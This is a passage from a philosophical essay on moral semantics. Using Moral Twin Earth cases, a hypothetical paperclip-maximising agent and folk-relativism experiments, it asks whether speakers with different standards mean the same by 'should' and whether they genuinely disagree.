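All the replies so far give some weight to what we feel inclined to say about the twins, but Dowell thinks we should give it none.

She begins with the comparison to Putnam. He asks us to decide whether the liquid on another planet is water, which requires us to use the word "water". If we need an implicit grasp of what counts as water in order to use the word, our answer is evidence about what "water" means. Horgan and Timmons instead ask us to judge whether two words in two languages mean the same, and one of those languages exists only in their story. An English speaker can be perfectly competent with "right" and have no reliable opinion on that.

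Dowell points out that it would be odd to expect such an opinion in other cases. Someone can talk successfully about elms without knowing how similar a foreign word's use would have to be for it to mean "elm". Children learn about 60,000 words by the end of high school, or about ten a day, often after hearing a word only once. A blind child who knows water by its taste and feel and a sighted child who knows it from the sea both learn the word "water", though they probably recognise water in quite different ways. Children also learn moral words early. If understanding "wrong" required knowing which foreign words would translate it, small children would need the skills of a linguist doing fieldwork.

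She also compares meaning with the idea of a biological process. Biologists decide whether two processes are of the same type by asking which classification explains the most, rather than by asking laypeople. We attribute meanings to words to explain how people use them to communicate, coordinate and gather information, so linguists should decide in the same way whether two words have the same meaning.

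This is a strong argument against treating one philosopher's reaction to Moral Twin Earth as data. But it doesn't show that Boyd is right, and it weakens the shared-proposition view as much as it weakens that view's rivals. If we can't tell whether the twins' word means "good", the impression that Ann and Clippy are arguing about the same subject is weak evidence that they are. Dowell prefers Ruth Millikan's theory, on which part of a word's meaning is the effect that has kept people using it. To apply this theory to Clippy, we would have to know what effect has kept its "should" in use, which is presumably the production of paperclips.

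### One speaker, no disagreement

In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Neil Sinhababu presents a case without twins. He asks you to imagine waking up in a strange bed, where an alien nurse tells you that your spaceship has crashed. You come from one of two planets, and she doesn't know which. To find out, she asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. You tell her it would be wrong.

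The nurse explains that people give your answer on D-Earth, where respect for persons regulates moral words. On C-Earth, where happiness regulates them, people say you should push. But your answer doesn't show which planet you are from, because the crash may have scrambled the part of your brain that makes moral judgments. Later she tells you the investigators have found that you are from C-Earth.

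On the causal theory, you have just learned that it is right to push the man. Sinhababu thinks almost nobody would accept this, and for utilitarian readers he adds K-Earth, where people's use of the word "right" tracks the killing of strangers. By contrast, if you had told the nurse that water is H2O, and then learned that your planet's lakes contain XYZ and that your beliefs about chemistry were a result of the crash, you would change your mind.

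Dowell's objection doesn't apply here, because you are just using your own moral words, as Putnam's readers use "water", rather than comparing languages or looking for a disagreement. Copp and Merli's distinction doesn't help either. You could tell yourself that pushing is morally right but that you don't care much about morality, but nothing the nurse said gave you any reason to think it is morally right.

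In Sinhababu's second case, Grim Arc, you hope that the racism and sexism in your society's moral tradition will fade. Then politicians who are proud of both win high office, and you wonder whether those attitudes might turn out to be the main influence on moral words over all of history. If they did, the causal theory would imply that racism is right. Sinhababu says that he would accept that water is XYZ if the evidence showed it, but that no evidence about the history of a word would persuade him that racism is right.

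A defender of Boyd could answer that tracking racism for centuries is not what Boyd means by regulation, because the causes have to make people's beliefs more accurate over time. But the defender then has to say what the beliefs become more accurate about. If it is racial hierarchy, the bad result comes back. If it is what is really good, Boyd is using the notion he set out to explain.

These cases are effective against any theory on which a speaker's surroundings or history determine what her moral words refer to. They don't count against Yudkowsky's theory, because he ties "right" to a standard in the speaker's head, and by that standard you still shouldn't push the man after the crash. Contextualists who use the speaker's own standard can give the same reply. We can also suppose that Clippy is the patient. The nurse tells it that it comes from Earth, that human goods regulate "should"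 there, and that brain damage caused its interest in paperclips. Clippy would go on using "should" to choose paperclips, just as you would go on refusing to push the man. We would expect this if each speaker's own standard fixed the reference, but we would expect it equally if practical role fixed a common reference and one of the speakers were badly wrong, so the hospital case gives us no reason to prefer either view.

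### Why Clippy is not a twin

Horgan and Timmons deliberately made the twins' practice like ours. The twins discuss people's well-being, resent wrongdoers, and blame one another. Much of what makes the twins' case persuasive is missing from Clippy's, because Clippy only decides what to do and does it.

Philosophers have long argued about which of these features makes a view a moral one. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* recalls Philippa Foot's reply to the idea that a moral principle is one we always follow and expect others to follow. Someone might never tread on the lines between paving stones and expect the same of everyone else, but this wouldn't be a moral principle. Foot thought morality has to be serious and has to concern human good and harm. G. J. Warnock listed four possible marks of a moral view, which we can use to compare the twins with Clippy and with a third agent, a Clippy that moralises.

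| Warnock's mark | The twins | Clippy | Moralising Clippy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings such as guilt and blame | yes | no | yes |
| Importance in how the agent lives | yes | yes | yes |
| Applies to everyone alike | yes | perhaps | yes |
| Concerns human happiness or needs | yes | no | no |

The moralising Clippy believes that everybody has a duty to make paperclips. It feels guilty when it wastes wire. It is indignant at Ann because she has never turned any part of her body into paperclips, and it would be ashamed to spare itself when its turn came to be made into them. It admires agents who gave up everything to make paperclips, and it thinks favouring one's own factory over a better one is corrupt.

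When this agent says "One should convert humans into paperclips", it seems much more natural to say that it contradicts Ann. It applies "should" to the same acts as before, so our reaction must have changed because the word's role did. This partly supports Hare, but Clippy's original "should" resembles only one part of what Ann means by the word, the last "ought" before action. We can translate it that way without supposing that Clippy has any moral opinions, only that it disagrees with Ann about what to do.

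Foot and Warnock would probably deny that the moralising Clippy's rule is a moral one. Warnock thought that the content of a view was likely to matter most, and paperclips have no more to do with human good than paving stones do. If that is right, the rule wouldn't be moral however guilty the agent felt. But requiring a moral view to concern human good seems too strict. Some people believe it is wrong to speak a sacred name or disturb an old grave that nobody visits, and their reason isn't anyone's happiness. We may find such beliefs hard to understand, but we don't usually deny that they are moral.

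Content does count for something, as we can see by changing it and leaving the role alone. Imagine an agent as cold as the original Clippy that uses "should" to choose whatever Ann's standard ranks first. It never feels guilt and never blames anyone, and it agrees with her about every case. Ann would translate its word as "should" without hesitation, and might only later notice that something was missing. So a word with the full moral role can survive strange content, and a word with the right content can survive a thin role. Clippy's has neither, which makes it the hardest of these agents to translate as a speaker of moral language. (Dowell would remind us that these are opinions about imaginary languages, including the opinion that Ann wouldn't hesitate.)

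### Spaniards, abolitionists and Babyeaters

A dispute on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky discussed his theory, shows why such a translation matters. It concerned the aliens in his story *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*. The human crew receive an enormous archive from the alien ship, and a programmer works out the language with an old statistical technique. Such techniques rely on how words occur together. If the aliens use a word when they praise, blame and argue about duties, the technique is likely to translate it as "morality", whatever they apply it to. Hare's criterion would give the same translation.

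In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky called that translation a mistake. He said morality is about saving babies, so the aliens' word must be about something else. One commenter asked how Yudkowsky could tell a mistranslation from a disagreement, and rewrote his speech to be about Spain. In the parody, morality is about protecting freedom, and the translation program wrongly renders the Spanish word as "morality". Once we corrected it, we and the Spaniards would agree about both what is moral and what is "familydutyhonoring". This is absurd, because *ética* just means "ethics".

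A second parody involves a dispute between speakers of the same language. A defender of slavery says that morality is about keeping the races in their proper relationship, and that the abolitionists have simply changed the subject. On his view, the two sides could agree about both morality and abolitionism. If Yudkowsky's way of talking is legitimate, it is hard to see why the defender of slavery couldn't use it too.

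One answer is that the defender of slavery is wrong about his own standard. Defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were content or couldn't look after themselves, and abolitionists produced evidence that this was false. Defenders who gave these reasons accepted that the welfare of enslaved people bears on whether slavery is right, so the abolitionists were correcting them on a subject they shared. Clippy never claimed that turning humans into paperclips would be good for them, so Ann has no such claim to correct.

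This test is usable but has an unwelcome consequence. Some slaveholders presumably knew the facts and didn't care. By this test, the better informed and more callous a slaveholder was, the less he disagreed with the abolitionists about right and wrong. Most of us would say he disagreed with them more than anyone. Judging by practical role gives the more natural answer here, since he used "right" to justify himself and to condemn people who helped slaves escape.

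Translating words by their practical role can also make too many of them moral. Another commenter imagined one murderer telling another, "We should dump the body in the river." If "should" is always moral, as Yudkowsky's usage suggests, the murderer has made a false moral claim, but it seems more likely that he was making a plan. The same commenter asked what it could mean to tell a Babyeater that we should sign a treaty banning antimatter weapons. Someone answered that an acceptable treaty would be right by human standards and "babyeating" by theirs, so each side would sign for its own reason. In both examples the speakers need a "should" for deciding things together, and translating it as a moral word would be a mistake. Yudkowsky made the corresponding point about "morality". If the word covered whatever any possible agent aims at, most of the subject would be about paperclips, cheesecake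 and needles, and very little would be about human flourishing. He thought "decision theory" would be a better name for that subject.

Someone else in the discussion proposed labeling "should", so that people would say "me-should", "us-should" or "Americans-should". Labels would prevent some confusion, but if an abolitionist had told a slaveholder that slavery was "abolitionist-wrong", the slaveholder would not have doubted it.

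Perhaps there is no exact point at which a difference in values becomes a difference in subject. We can build a series of agents between Ann and Clippy by giving paperclips a weight *w* and human lives a weight 1 − *w*, and scoring each outcome by its share of the possible lives and of the possible paperclips. An agent with *w* = 0.49 gives outcome A about 0.51 and outcome C 0.49, so it says that one shouldn't convert humans. An agent with *w* = 0.51 says that one should. These two agents have almost the same values, so it would be very strange if they had different subjects just because their verdicts differ. Yet if each small step leaves the subject unchanged, Ann and Clippy have the same subject too. Hare would accept this conclusion, provided that the word's role stayed the same throughout the series.

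Someone who thinks that content or causes matter has to say that the word stops meaning "should" somewhere in the series. Merli discusses a similar series of possible worlds and replies that our intuitions become less trustworthy as the worlds become less like our own. Boyd allows that a word can partly refer to each of two properties, as "weight" arguably did before anyone distinguished weight from mass. An agent near the middle of the series might then be talking partly about what Ann is talking about. Some of her arguments would still be useful to it, because evidence that conversion kills more people than it had thought could change its mind.

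## Whether disagreement needs contradictory propositions

If Clippy's "should" means something different from Ann's, or takes its standard from a different speaker, it seems to follow that the two don't disagree. Many philosophers think this is enough to refute any theory with that result. Their argument, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, runs:

1. When Ann says "One shouldn't convert humans into paperclips" and Clippy replies that one should, they disagree.
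2. Two speakers disagree only if their statements can't both be true.
3. On contextualism and on the fixed-reference view, Ann's statement and Clippy's are both true.
4. So both views are false.

In *Disagreement Lost and Found*, Finlay calls this the problem of lost disagreement. Defenders of the shared-proposition view can accept the whole argument. Truth relativists and expressivists can accept something like it, if we let them explain in their own terms what makes two statements incompatible.

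Contextualists and defenders of the fixed-reference view have to reject a premise. Yudkowsky denies that Ann and Clippy disagree. Most contextualists say that they disagree but deny that disagreement requires incompatible statements.

### One proton or two

Two people can disagree even when both of their statements are true. In an example from Plunkett and Sundell, one person says there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another replies, "No, there are two." On a widely held account of number words, "one" strictly means "at least one". We take a speaker to mean "exactly one" because she would have given a higher number if she had known of more. Helium has two protons, so both statements are true on this account. The speakers still disagree, because the first believes there is exactly one proton and has conveyed this without strictly saying it.

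Plunkett and Sundell still hold that disagreement requires some incompatibility. On their principle, if two people disagree, each accepts something, such as a proposition or a plan, that nobody could rationally accept along with what the other accepts. The principle concerns what people think, whether or not they say it. For example, David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about how to do philosophy, although Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born.

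So a contextualist can grant that Ann and Clippy both speak truly, but must then find something else they disagree about. There may be several candidates, which Finlay compares to a Tintin story in which a hotel detective looks for one kidnapped dog and returns with seventeen. The contextualist has to identify the disagreement we thought we heard when Clippy answered Ann.

### A quarrel over a word

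Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are cooking. Oscar says that it is spicy, and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but nothing has settled in advance how hot a chili must be to count as "spicy". Plunkett and Sundell think that each speaks truly by a different threshold and is pressing the other to adopt it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation, which is a dispute over how to use a word, carried on by using the word rather than talking about it. Oscar and Callie have a good reason to argue, because once everyone in the kitchen calls the chili spicy, nobody will add more spice.

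People can negotiate like this even when they know that they mean different things. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a British and an American employee of a catering company who are writing a menu. The British employee says that burgers come with chips, and the American says that they don't. Both know that burgers come with french fries and that Americans use "chips" for what the British call crisps, so they are arguing about what to print.

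Plunkett and Sundell suggest that the speakers in the Moral Twin Earth story may be doing something similar. Suppose a utilitarian from Earth says that it is often morally right to lie to make people happy, and a Kantian twin says that it never is. Each may speak truly in his own language. But what people call "morally right" guides how they treat one another and hold one another responsible, so each speaker wants the expression to stand for his own concept.

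Ann and Clippy could have a similar stake in the word "should". A factory manager might have resolved to do whatever "one should do" without having decided whose usage to follow. Ann and Clippy would both want to influence that decision, but their interests would be opposed, unlike those of two caterers who both want a menu that customers understand.

When no third party is listening, it is hard to see what Ann or Clippy would gain by winning an argument over how to use the word "should". Clippy would give up the word for one extra paperclip and say "clippyflurph" instead. That would end any dispute about the word, but Clippy could still start the machines, and Ann would hardly think that they had settled their disagreement.

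Finlay makes a similar objection to metalinguistic accounts in general. A moral disagreement seems to be about what people do, but these accounts make it about how we talk. He imagines Immanuel telling Gottfried that one ought to tell the truth even to axe-wielding murderers, while Jeremy, in a separate conversation, tells John that one ought not to. Immanuel and Jeremy disagree, even though Jeremy may have no opinion about how anyone should talk to Gottfried. Jeremy might even be glad that Immanuel talks that way, if he thinks Gottfried always tries to do the opposite of what he ought.

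Some defenders of metalinguistic accounts reply that they want to explain only what happens when people argue. Plunkett and Sundell want to explain unspoken disagreements too. They say that before the utilitarian and the Kantian meet, they already have incompatible views about which concept people should use in organising their lives.

Finlay thinks that this kind of disagreement is no longer about language but is still about the wrong topic. Suppose Jeremy had told John only that magistrates should sometimes convict people they know are innocent. This would show that Jeremy and Immanuel accept different standards, but it wouldn't be a disagreement about what to tell a murderer.

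Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge a further difficulty with the word "should". People who dispute how they should use "athlete" can rely on the word "should" while they argue, but they have nothing so stable to rely on if they dispute how they should use "should" itself. Contextualism makes this worse. If Ann says that people should use the word her way, her claim is true by her standard, and Clippy's rival claim is true by its standard, so we again have to explain how they disagree.

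Plunkett and Sundell allow that people who disagree using the most basic normative words may have to be making incompatible statements. They add that nobody has established which words are basic, and that "moral obligation" may not be one of them, since some philosophers explain it in other normative terms. But a "should" whose only function is to settle what to do is an obvious candidate, and Clippy uses this "should".

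### A clash over what to do

Björnsson and Finlay explain the disagreement by what people want done. Their example is Huckleberry Finn's belief that he ought to turn in Jim, which most readers of the novel reject. If Huck's standard requires him to turn Jim in and ours forbids it, his belief and ours may both be true. But we and Huck still differ over what to do in a situation like his, and Björnsson and Finlay think this matters more to both sides than the truth of any statement about what one ought to do.

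Applied to Ann, their account works in steps:

1. Ann says that conversion is ruled out by a certain standard, which she doesn't name.
2. Since she is making a moral claim of her own, her listeners take it that she accepts this standard.
3. Accepting a moral standard normally involves preferring that people follow it.
4. So Ann has conveyed that she prefers people not to convert humans.

Clippy conveys the opposite preference in the same way, and the two preferences can't both be satisfied. Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. He made the attitude part of the meaning of moral words. Björnsson and Finlay instead give "should" the descriptive meaning that Kratzer gives it, and on their view Ann's preference comes across much as "exactly one" does in the remark about helium. Finlay later argued that this "quasi-expressivist" account is the best available to contextualists.

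Explaining disagreement by incompatible preferences avoids several of the problems with negotiations over words. Immanuel and Jeremy have incompatible preferences about the same kind of act even if they never meet. Like Bob and Sally, people who argue about what someone should do often can't tell whether they share a standard. On a metalinguistic account, they then wouldn't know whether they were arguing about the act or about the word. But their preferences about the act are incompatible whether or not they share a standard.

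Someone can accept a standard without having the matching preference. Björnsson and Finlay concede that a person may hope that a political opponent behaves badly, because this would show that he is unfit for office, even though she thinks that he ought to behave well. The attitude that matters must therefore be more specific than a preference about what happens.

The staple agent is a harder problem, as it was for expressivists. Ann seems to disagree with its view that conversion is optional, but it has no preference that clashes with hers. Similarly, a vegetarian who thinks eating meat is wrong disagrees with a husband who thinks it is optional, even if he is content to eat lentils every night. Something other than a clash of preferences must explain these disagreements.

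Contextualists also have to explain why Ann can tell Clippy "That's false". People usually can't reply this way when only their preferences conflict. Finlay discusses two people deciding where to have dinner. If one says "I like Mexican", the other can't answer "That's false, I like Thai", although their preferences for the evening are incompatible.

In 2010, Björnsson and Finlay proposed that when we call someone's moral claim false, we are assessing the proposition his sentence would have expressed relative to our own standard. So Ann would be denying that her own standard requires conversion, which is the question that matters to her. But this explanation also seems to allow replies that nobody would make, such as answering "I prefer that we have Mexican" with "That's false" to mean that you don't prefer it yourself.

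Finlay now adds that most speakers don't notice that "ought" is relative to a standard, though they all know that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. People who argue about right and wrong are often discussing the same proposition, so they tend to assume that they always are. This is plausible for most human arguments, but it explains Clippy's case less well, because Clippy knows every relevant fact. If contextualism is true, Clippy presumably knows that, and it should see that "That's false" is the wrong reply to Ann.

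### Beliefs behind the words

Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, defend a theory on which a moral word refers to whatever best fits its role in a community's shared moral theory. In their example, Sonya comes from Earth and Kano from another world, whose people have a similar but slightly different moral theory. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says that it isn't. Elliott and Isserow grant, for the sake of argument, that the speakers' moral words refer to different properties and that both statements are true, but they still think Sonya and Kano probably disagree.

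They distinguish a disagreement, which is having incompatible beliefs about some question, from a dispute, in which people try to put what they take to be a disagreement into words. People can misunderstand each other in a dispute and still have a real disagreement. Suppose Kano says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun. Sonya is horrified, but then learns that "conscious" in his language means "able to speak". They still disagree, because he thinks that it is fine to torture anyone who can speak, and she does not. If his word "torture" had instead meant "play with", and he only wanted to play with puppies, there would have been no disagreement behind the dispute.

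In the charity case, the disagreement comes from what Sonya and Kano believe about reasons. Sonya thinks there are usually weighty reasons, unrelated to self-interest, to do what is obligatory, so she believes there are such reasons to give to charity. Kano connects his own word with weighty reasons in the same way, but he thinks the word doesn't apply to charity, so he believes there are no such reasons to give. These beliefs are incompatible, even though neither speaker has stated them.

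Elliott and Isserow agree with the critics that disagreement requires incompatible beliefs. They reject only the assumption that the speakers must have stated those beliefs. Their explanation also requires the two moral theories to be alike in most respects. If people on Kano's world called an act "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, and said that doing what is "obligatory" helps you lose fat, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

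Clippy is more like these fitness enthusiasts than like Kano. It doesn't connect "should" with blame or distinguish moral reasons from selfish ones, and it knows as much as Ann about what conversion involves. Perhaps Ann and Clippy have incompatible beliefs about what one ought to do all things considered, a concept that Elliott and Isserow think Sonya and Kano can share. But if they share it, they have a common proposition to disagree about, and the shared-proposition view is right about that "ought". If they don't share it because each uses "ought" relative to a different standard, their beliefs are compatible again.

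Elliott and Isserow consider communities that differ in all their normative concepts, including this one. They reply that two normative theories that are similar enough will probably still contain incompatible claims about the non-normative world. For example, moral theories help predict how people with certain virtues will behave. But a disagreement about the non-normative world ought to end once both sides learn the facts. The disagreement with the twins was supposed to continue even after both sides learned these facts, and Ann and Clippy already know all of them.

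### Paperclips against pencils

Disagreement is different from conflict and from having something to argue about, though it often comes with both. People are in conflict when they want things that can't both happen. The badminton players are in conflict without disagreeing. Lewis disagreed with Hegel, but they weren't in conflict. People have something to argue about when one could give the other a reason to think again, but two people can disagree even if their minds are closed to such reasons.

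Suppose a brother and sister are deciding whether to move their father into a care home. The sister worries that their father will fall, and the brother worries that their father will be miserable there. They are in conflict and have a lot to argue about, because each has noticed things the other hasn't and either might come to weigh safety and independence differently. All the replies to the lost-disagreement argument work well here. The siblings have incompatible preferences and probably some incompatible beliefs, and they may be negotiating what to count as "neglect". If they share a standard, as siblings often do, contextualists can even say that their statements are incompatible.

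Now suppose Clippy meets a pencil maximiser, which values only the number of pencils in the world, and they find a tonne of metal. Clippy says that one should make it into paperclips, and the pencil maximiser says that one should make it into the bands that hold erasers on pencils. Both know all the facts, and neither would change its values after any amount of reflection.

| | Brother and sister | Ann and Clippy | Clippy and the pencil maximiser |
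|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | yes | yes | yes |
| Something to argue about | yes | no | no |
| Reason to negotiate over a word | perhaps | only if others act on the word | only if others act on the word |
| Incompatible preferences | yes | yes | yes |
| Incompatible beliefs about the facts | probably | no | no |

The entries for Ann and Clippy are the same as those for the two maximisers. So if a clash of preferences is enough for Ann and Clippy to disagree about what one should do, the two maximisers disagree as well. Yudkowsky says the maximisers don't disagree about anything, and many people will find this natural, because each would accept everything the other says about metal, paperclips and pencils. The maximisers need a way to divide the metal or win a fight. Contextualists who agree with him can't explain Ann's disagreement with Clippy by the clash of preferences alone.

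The shared-proposition view doesn't remove the difficulty. If a word means "should" whenever an agent uses it to decide what to do, then the two maximisers contradict each other about the metal, and both may be wrong. If the word must also be connected with guilt and blame to mean "should", then the maximisers don't contradict each other, but Clippy doesn't contradict Ann either.

Perhaps Ann disagrees with Clippy, but Clippy doesn't disagree with her. She thinks that Clippy is doing something terrible, while Clippy merely finds her in the way. Finlay mentions cases in which only one of two people seems to disagree with the other, and contextualists cite these to support their view. If disagreement consisted in making incompatible statements, it would always be mutual, because incompatibility is mutual. But a clash of preferences is mutual too, so contextualists would need to find something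 else in Ann's attitude that Clippy's lacks.

### Accepting the loss

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the two maximisers can likewise say that Ann and Clippy are in conflict, perhaps a deadly one, but don't disagree. If so, a theory on which both their statements are true leaves out no real disagreement, though its defenders would have to explain why the two seem to disagree.

Björnsson and Finlay mention, but don't rely on, the possibility that we may feel we disagree with someone because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that he shares our standard. This assumption is often reasonable even after years of argument, since a shared standard can be hard to apply. This explanation would also explain why the impression of disagreement weakens as people's standards diverge. They suggest that Huck's belief seems to contradict ours more clearly than do the moral beliefs of a New Guinean headhunter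 who had never met outsiders.

Ann, however, knows that Clippy doesn't share her standard, and still feels that they disagree. A defender of this explanation can reply that the habit persists despite this knowledge, because almost everyone Ann has argued with about right and wrong has shared most of her values. Similarly, someone who bumps into a waxwork may apologise to it even though he knows what it is.

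The shared vocabulary probably also contributes to the impression that Clippy has made a false statement. Suppose Clippy never says "should" and only announces that conversion is clippyflurph. Ann would be as opposed to Clippy as ever and would still cry "No!", but she might mean "No, don't do it!" Björnsson and Finlay point out that this is often a more natural way to reject a decision than "No, that's false!" The impression that Clippy has said something false is much weaker in this case, which suggests that it came partly from hearing the English word.

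It is easy to accept that there is no disagreement with Clippy, but harder to accept this about human beings. The callous slaveholder who knew all the facts would also turn out not to disagree with the abolitionists. If we make an exception for him because of the part that the word "right" played in his life, we no longer have a reason to deny that Ann disagrees with the Clippy that moralises.

### When both say the same sentence

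Suppose again that humans run the wire factories, so that outcome A contains the most paperclips. Ann and Clippy can both sincerely say, "One shouldn't convert humans into paperclips." They seem to agree on this, at least. But on both contextualism and the fixed-reference view, Ann has said something about people's lives and happiness, while Clippy has said something about paperclips, and either statement could be true while the other was false. Finlay calls this the problem of lost agreement and says that philosophers have widely overlooked it.

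Ann and Clippy each believe what the other has said, but that is not enough for them to agree. Ann knows that outcome A contains the most paperclips, and Clippy knows that it is the best outcome for people. But each also believes what the other has said with the original figures, where Clippy says that one should convert humans. If believing what the other has said were enough for agreement, they would agree just as much in that case.

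Some accounts of how speakers with different standards can disagree can't also explain how they agree. Suppose a metalinguistic account explains Ann and Clippy's moral disagreements as negotiations over which standard to use. When both sincerely say the same sentence, neither has changed standards, so the account would imply that they are still negotiating and therefore still disagree.

Finlay explains this agreement by matching preferences, just as he explains the earlier disagreement by clashing ones. Ann and Clippy both want people not to convert humans, so they agree in attitude. This is an advantage over the metalinguistic account, because on Finlay's account Ann and Clippy agree about what to do, which is all they need to vote the same way or guard the factories together.

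Two people can agree about what to do without agreeing with what the other has said. Suppose two trustees both want to close a museum for a month, one because the roof leaks and the other because the staff are exhausted. If each states only their own reason, neither has yet agreed with the other's statement. Contextualists have to say that Ann and Clippy are in much the same position, and that it only looks different because they use the same words. This may be acceptable for Clippy, but it is stranger for a Christian and a utilitarian who both say that slavery is wrong, since most of us would say that they agree about slavery itself and not only about abolishing it.

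Matching preferences also fail to explain agreement about what is optional. With the original figures, Clippy and the staple agent can both say, "It is not the case that one shouldn't convert humans." They seem to agree that there is nothing wrong with conversion. But Clippy wants conversion and the staple agent doesn't care, so they have no preference in common. Their lack of opposition can't explain the agreement, because the undecided visitor doesn't oppose conversion either. Contextualists who follow Finlay therefore need an attitude that Clippy and the staple agent share and the visitor lacks. Expressivists have been looking for the same attitude in order to explain "not".

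## What speakers' judgements and reports show

When Ann and Clippy both sincerely say the test sentence, other people can easily report their agreement: "They both think that one shouldn't convert humans into paperclips." Linguists use reports like this and a few other tests to find out how a word depends on its context. Psychologists have instead described disputes much like Ann and Clippy's to students and paid volunteers and asked them who is mistaken.

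### Four tests

The tests compare moral "should" with "I" and other familiar words that depend on context. "Local" usually means near the speaker, but it can mean near someone else. "Tall" depends on a comparison, as in the example of George the basketball player, and "tasty" seems to depend on somebody's tastes. The table gives the usual armchair judgements, though people dispute some of them.

| Word | Can someone in a different context reply "No, that's false"? | Can she report the speaker's view in the same words? | Can one report cover two people in different contexts? | Must speakers take the claim back when their context changes? |
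|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | no | no | no | no |
| local | no | yes | yes | no |
| tall | yes, at first | yes | yes | no |
| tasty | yes | yes | yes | disputed |
| moral "should" | yes | yes | yes | usually |

If Greg says "I am hungry", Molly can't reply "No, that's false, I've just eaten", and she can't report his opinion by saying "Greg thinks that I am hungry". The word "local" also rules out this kind of reply, but it allows this kind of report. Suppose Ann, who lives in Leeds, phones a friend in Lyon and complains that the local bakery has closed. He can't call this false on the grounds that his own bakery is open, but he can tell his wife that Ann thinks the local bakery has closed. If Ann later moves to Lyon, she doesn't have to take her complaint back.

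Moral "should" behaves unlike "I", so contextualists do better to compare it with words like "tall". The reply "That's false" is still a problem for them. The shared-proposition view, truth relativism and expressivism all predict that Ann can properly say this to Clippy, while contextualism and the fixed-reference view predict that she can't once she knows what Clippy means. Finlay explains such replies by saying that most speakers don't notice that "ought" depends on a standard. A similar explanation works well for "tall". A tailor and a basketball coach might argue briefly about whether George is tall, but they will stop when they realise that only the coach is comparing him with other players. Ann, however, continues to disagree with Clippy even though she knows just as well that Clippy is using a different standard.

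Retraction distinguishes between fewer theories, because truth relativists, shared-proposition theorists and expressivists can all explain why Ann would take back the test sentence after taking the drug. It mainly counts against theories on which her earlier and later claims are simply about different things.

### Reporting what Clippy believes

In the original example, Ann can tell her sister, "Clippy believes that one should convert humans." On the simplest version of contextualism, "should" takes the speaker's standard, so Ann's report would mean that Clippy believes converting humans is best for people's lives and happiness. Clippy doesn't believe that, so the report would be false on this theory, though it sounds plainly true.

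The fixed-reference view has the same result. Yudkowsky could accept that result and say that Ann has mistranslated Clippy, who believes that conversion is clippyflurph. Since he presumes that humans share a standard, he would have to correct only our reports about creatures like Clippy. Shared-proposition theorists, relativists and expressivists don't have to correct any reports.

Contextualists can reply that "believes" changes the standard for "ought". Beddor proposes a rule that takes the standard from the believer's desires, and points out that linguists have proposed similar rules for other words. "Ana believes that Kendra could be stuck in traffic" is naturally read as being about what Ana's information leaves open, so it can be true even if the person reporting it can see Kendra at home. Several linguists propose that "could" depends on the believer's information when it follows "believes",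 but only when "could" concerns information and not, say, physical possibility. Similarly, "believes" doesn't always have to change the standard for "ought". "Ana believes hospital visitors ought to leave by 8pm" can mean only that she thinks the regulations require it, whether or not she cares.

This reply makes Ann's report true, but it has trouble with a simple argument:

1. Clippy believes that one should convert humans.
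2. It is not the case that one should convert humans.
3. So Clippy believes something false.

The argument sounds valid, but it isn't if the standard changes from Clippy's in the first line to Ann's in the second. The same argument about the bakery is obviously bad. Ann's friend can't conclude that she is mistaken merely from her belief that the local bakery has closed and the fact that his own local bakery is open. Contextualists have to explain why we notice the change with "local" but not with "should".

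They do better with the report that covers both speakers. Suppose that humans run the wire factories, and Ann's sister says, "They both think that one shouldn't convert humans." If the sister's own standard, which is like Ann's, applied throughout, the report would mean that both believe people do best if none are converted. That would be true in this case, but also with the original figures, when Clippy wants to put everyone through the machines. If "believes" or "thinks" makes each believer's own standard apply, the report is true in the factory case and false with the original figures, as it should be. Similarly, "Ann and Greg both drank at a local bar" can be true when they were in different towns.

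So the report can be true even if Ann and Clippy believe different propositions. "There is something they both believe, namely that one shouldn't convert humans" seems to require a single proposition, just as "There is a bar where they both drank" requires a single bar. But people count beliefs loosely. We can say that two brothers believe the same thing, namely that they are the better driver, although their beliefs conflict.

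### The pentagon makers

These judgements about language often come from philosophers with a theory to defend, which is one reason to ask other people. Early experiments seemed to favour the shared-proposition view. Shaun Nichols asked people about two characters who disagree over whether it is okay to hit others just because you feel like it. About 78 per cent said one character was right and the other wrong, and the rest said there was no fact of the matter. When Wainryb and colleagues asked children about a similar dispute, all the five- and seven-year-olds and 94 per cent of the nine-year-olds said only one side could be right.

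Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that participants had been imagining people like themselves. Someone in Boston who hears a stranger deny that January is a winter month will probably think the stranger is wrong, unless she remembers that he might be Australian. To test this, the researchers gave 223 students in New York a questionnaire about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case a classmate thinks the act is wrong and another character thinks it is permissible. The other character was Sam, an ordinary student at the same college; a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon; or a Pentar, from another planet.

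The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that "at least one of them must be wrong". The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The answers about the Pentar varied so widely, though, that more than a few students must have chosen 4, the midpoint, or higher.

Pentars are much like Clippy. They have no interest in friendship or love, and their main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. But stabbing a passer-by doesn't make any pentagons, and the Pentar says only that the stabbing is permissible. This judgement is closer to the staple agent's view that conversion is optional than to Clippy's view that one should convert humans. The students might have answered differently about a Pentar who thought one should cut people up into pentagons.

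In Singapore, 151 students gave the same pattern of answers, but the other character's background accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation, compared with 16 per cent in New York. When 61 students in South Carolina rated all three characters, they still treated them differently, so they seem to have thought the difference was justified. In another experiment, the nationality of the person who committed the act, American or Algerian, made no overall difference. The answers depended instead on who was judging the act, as we would expect if the standard belongs to the speaker and not to the person who acted.

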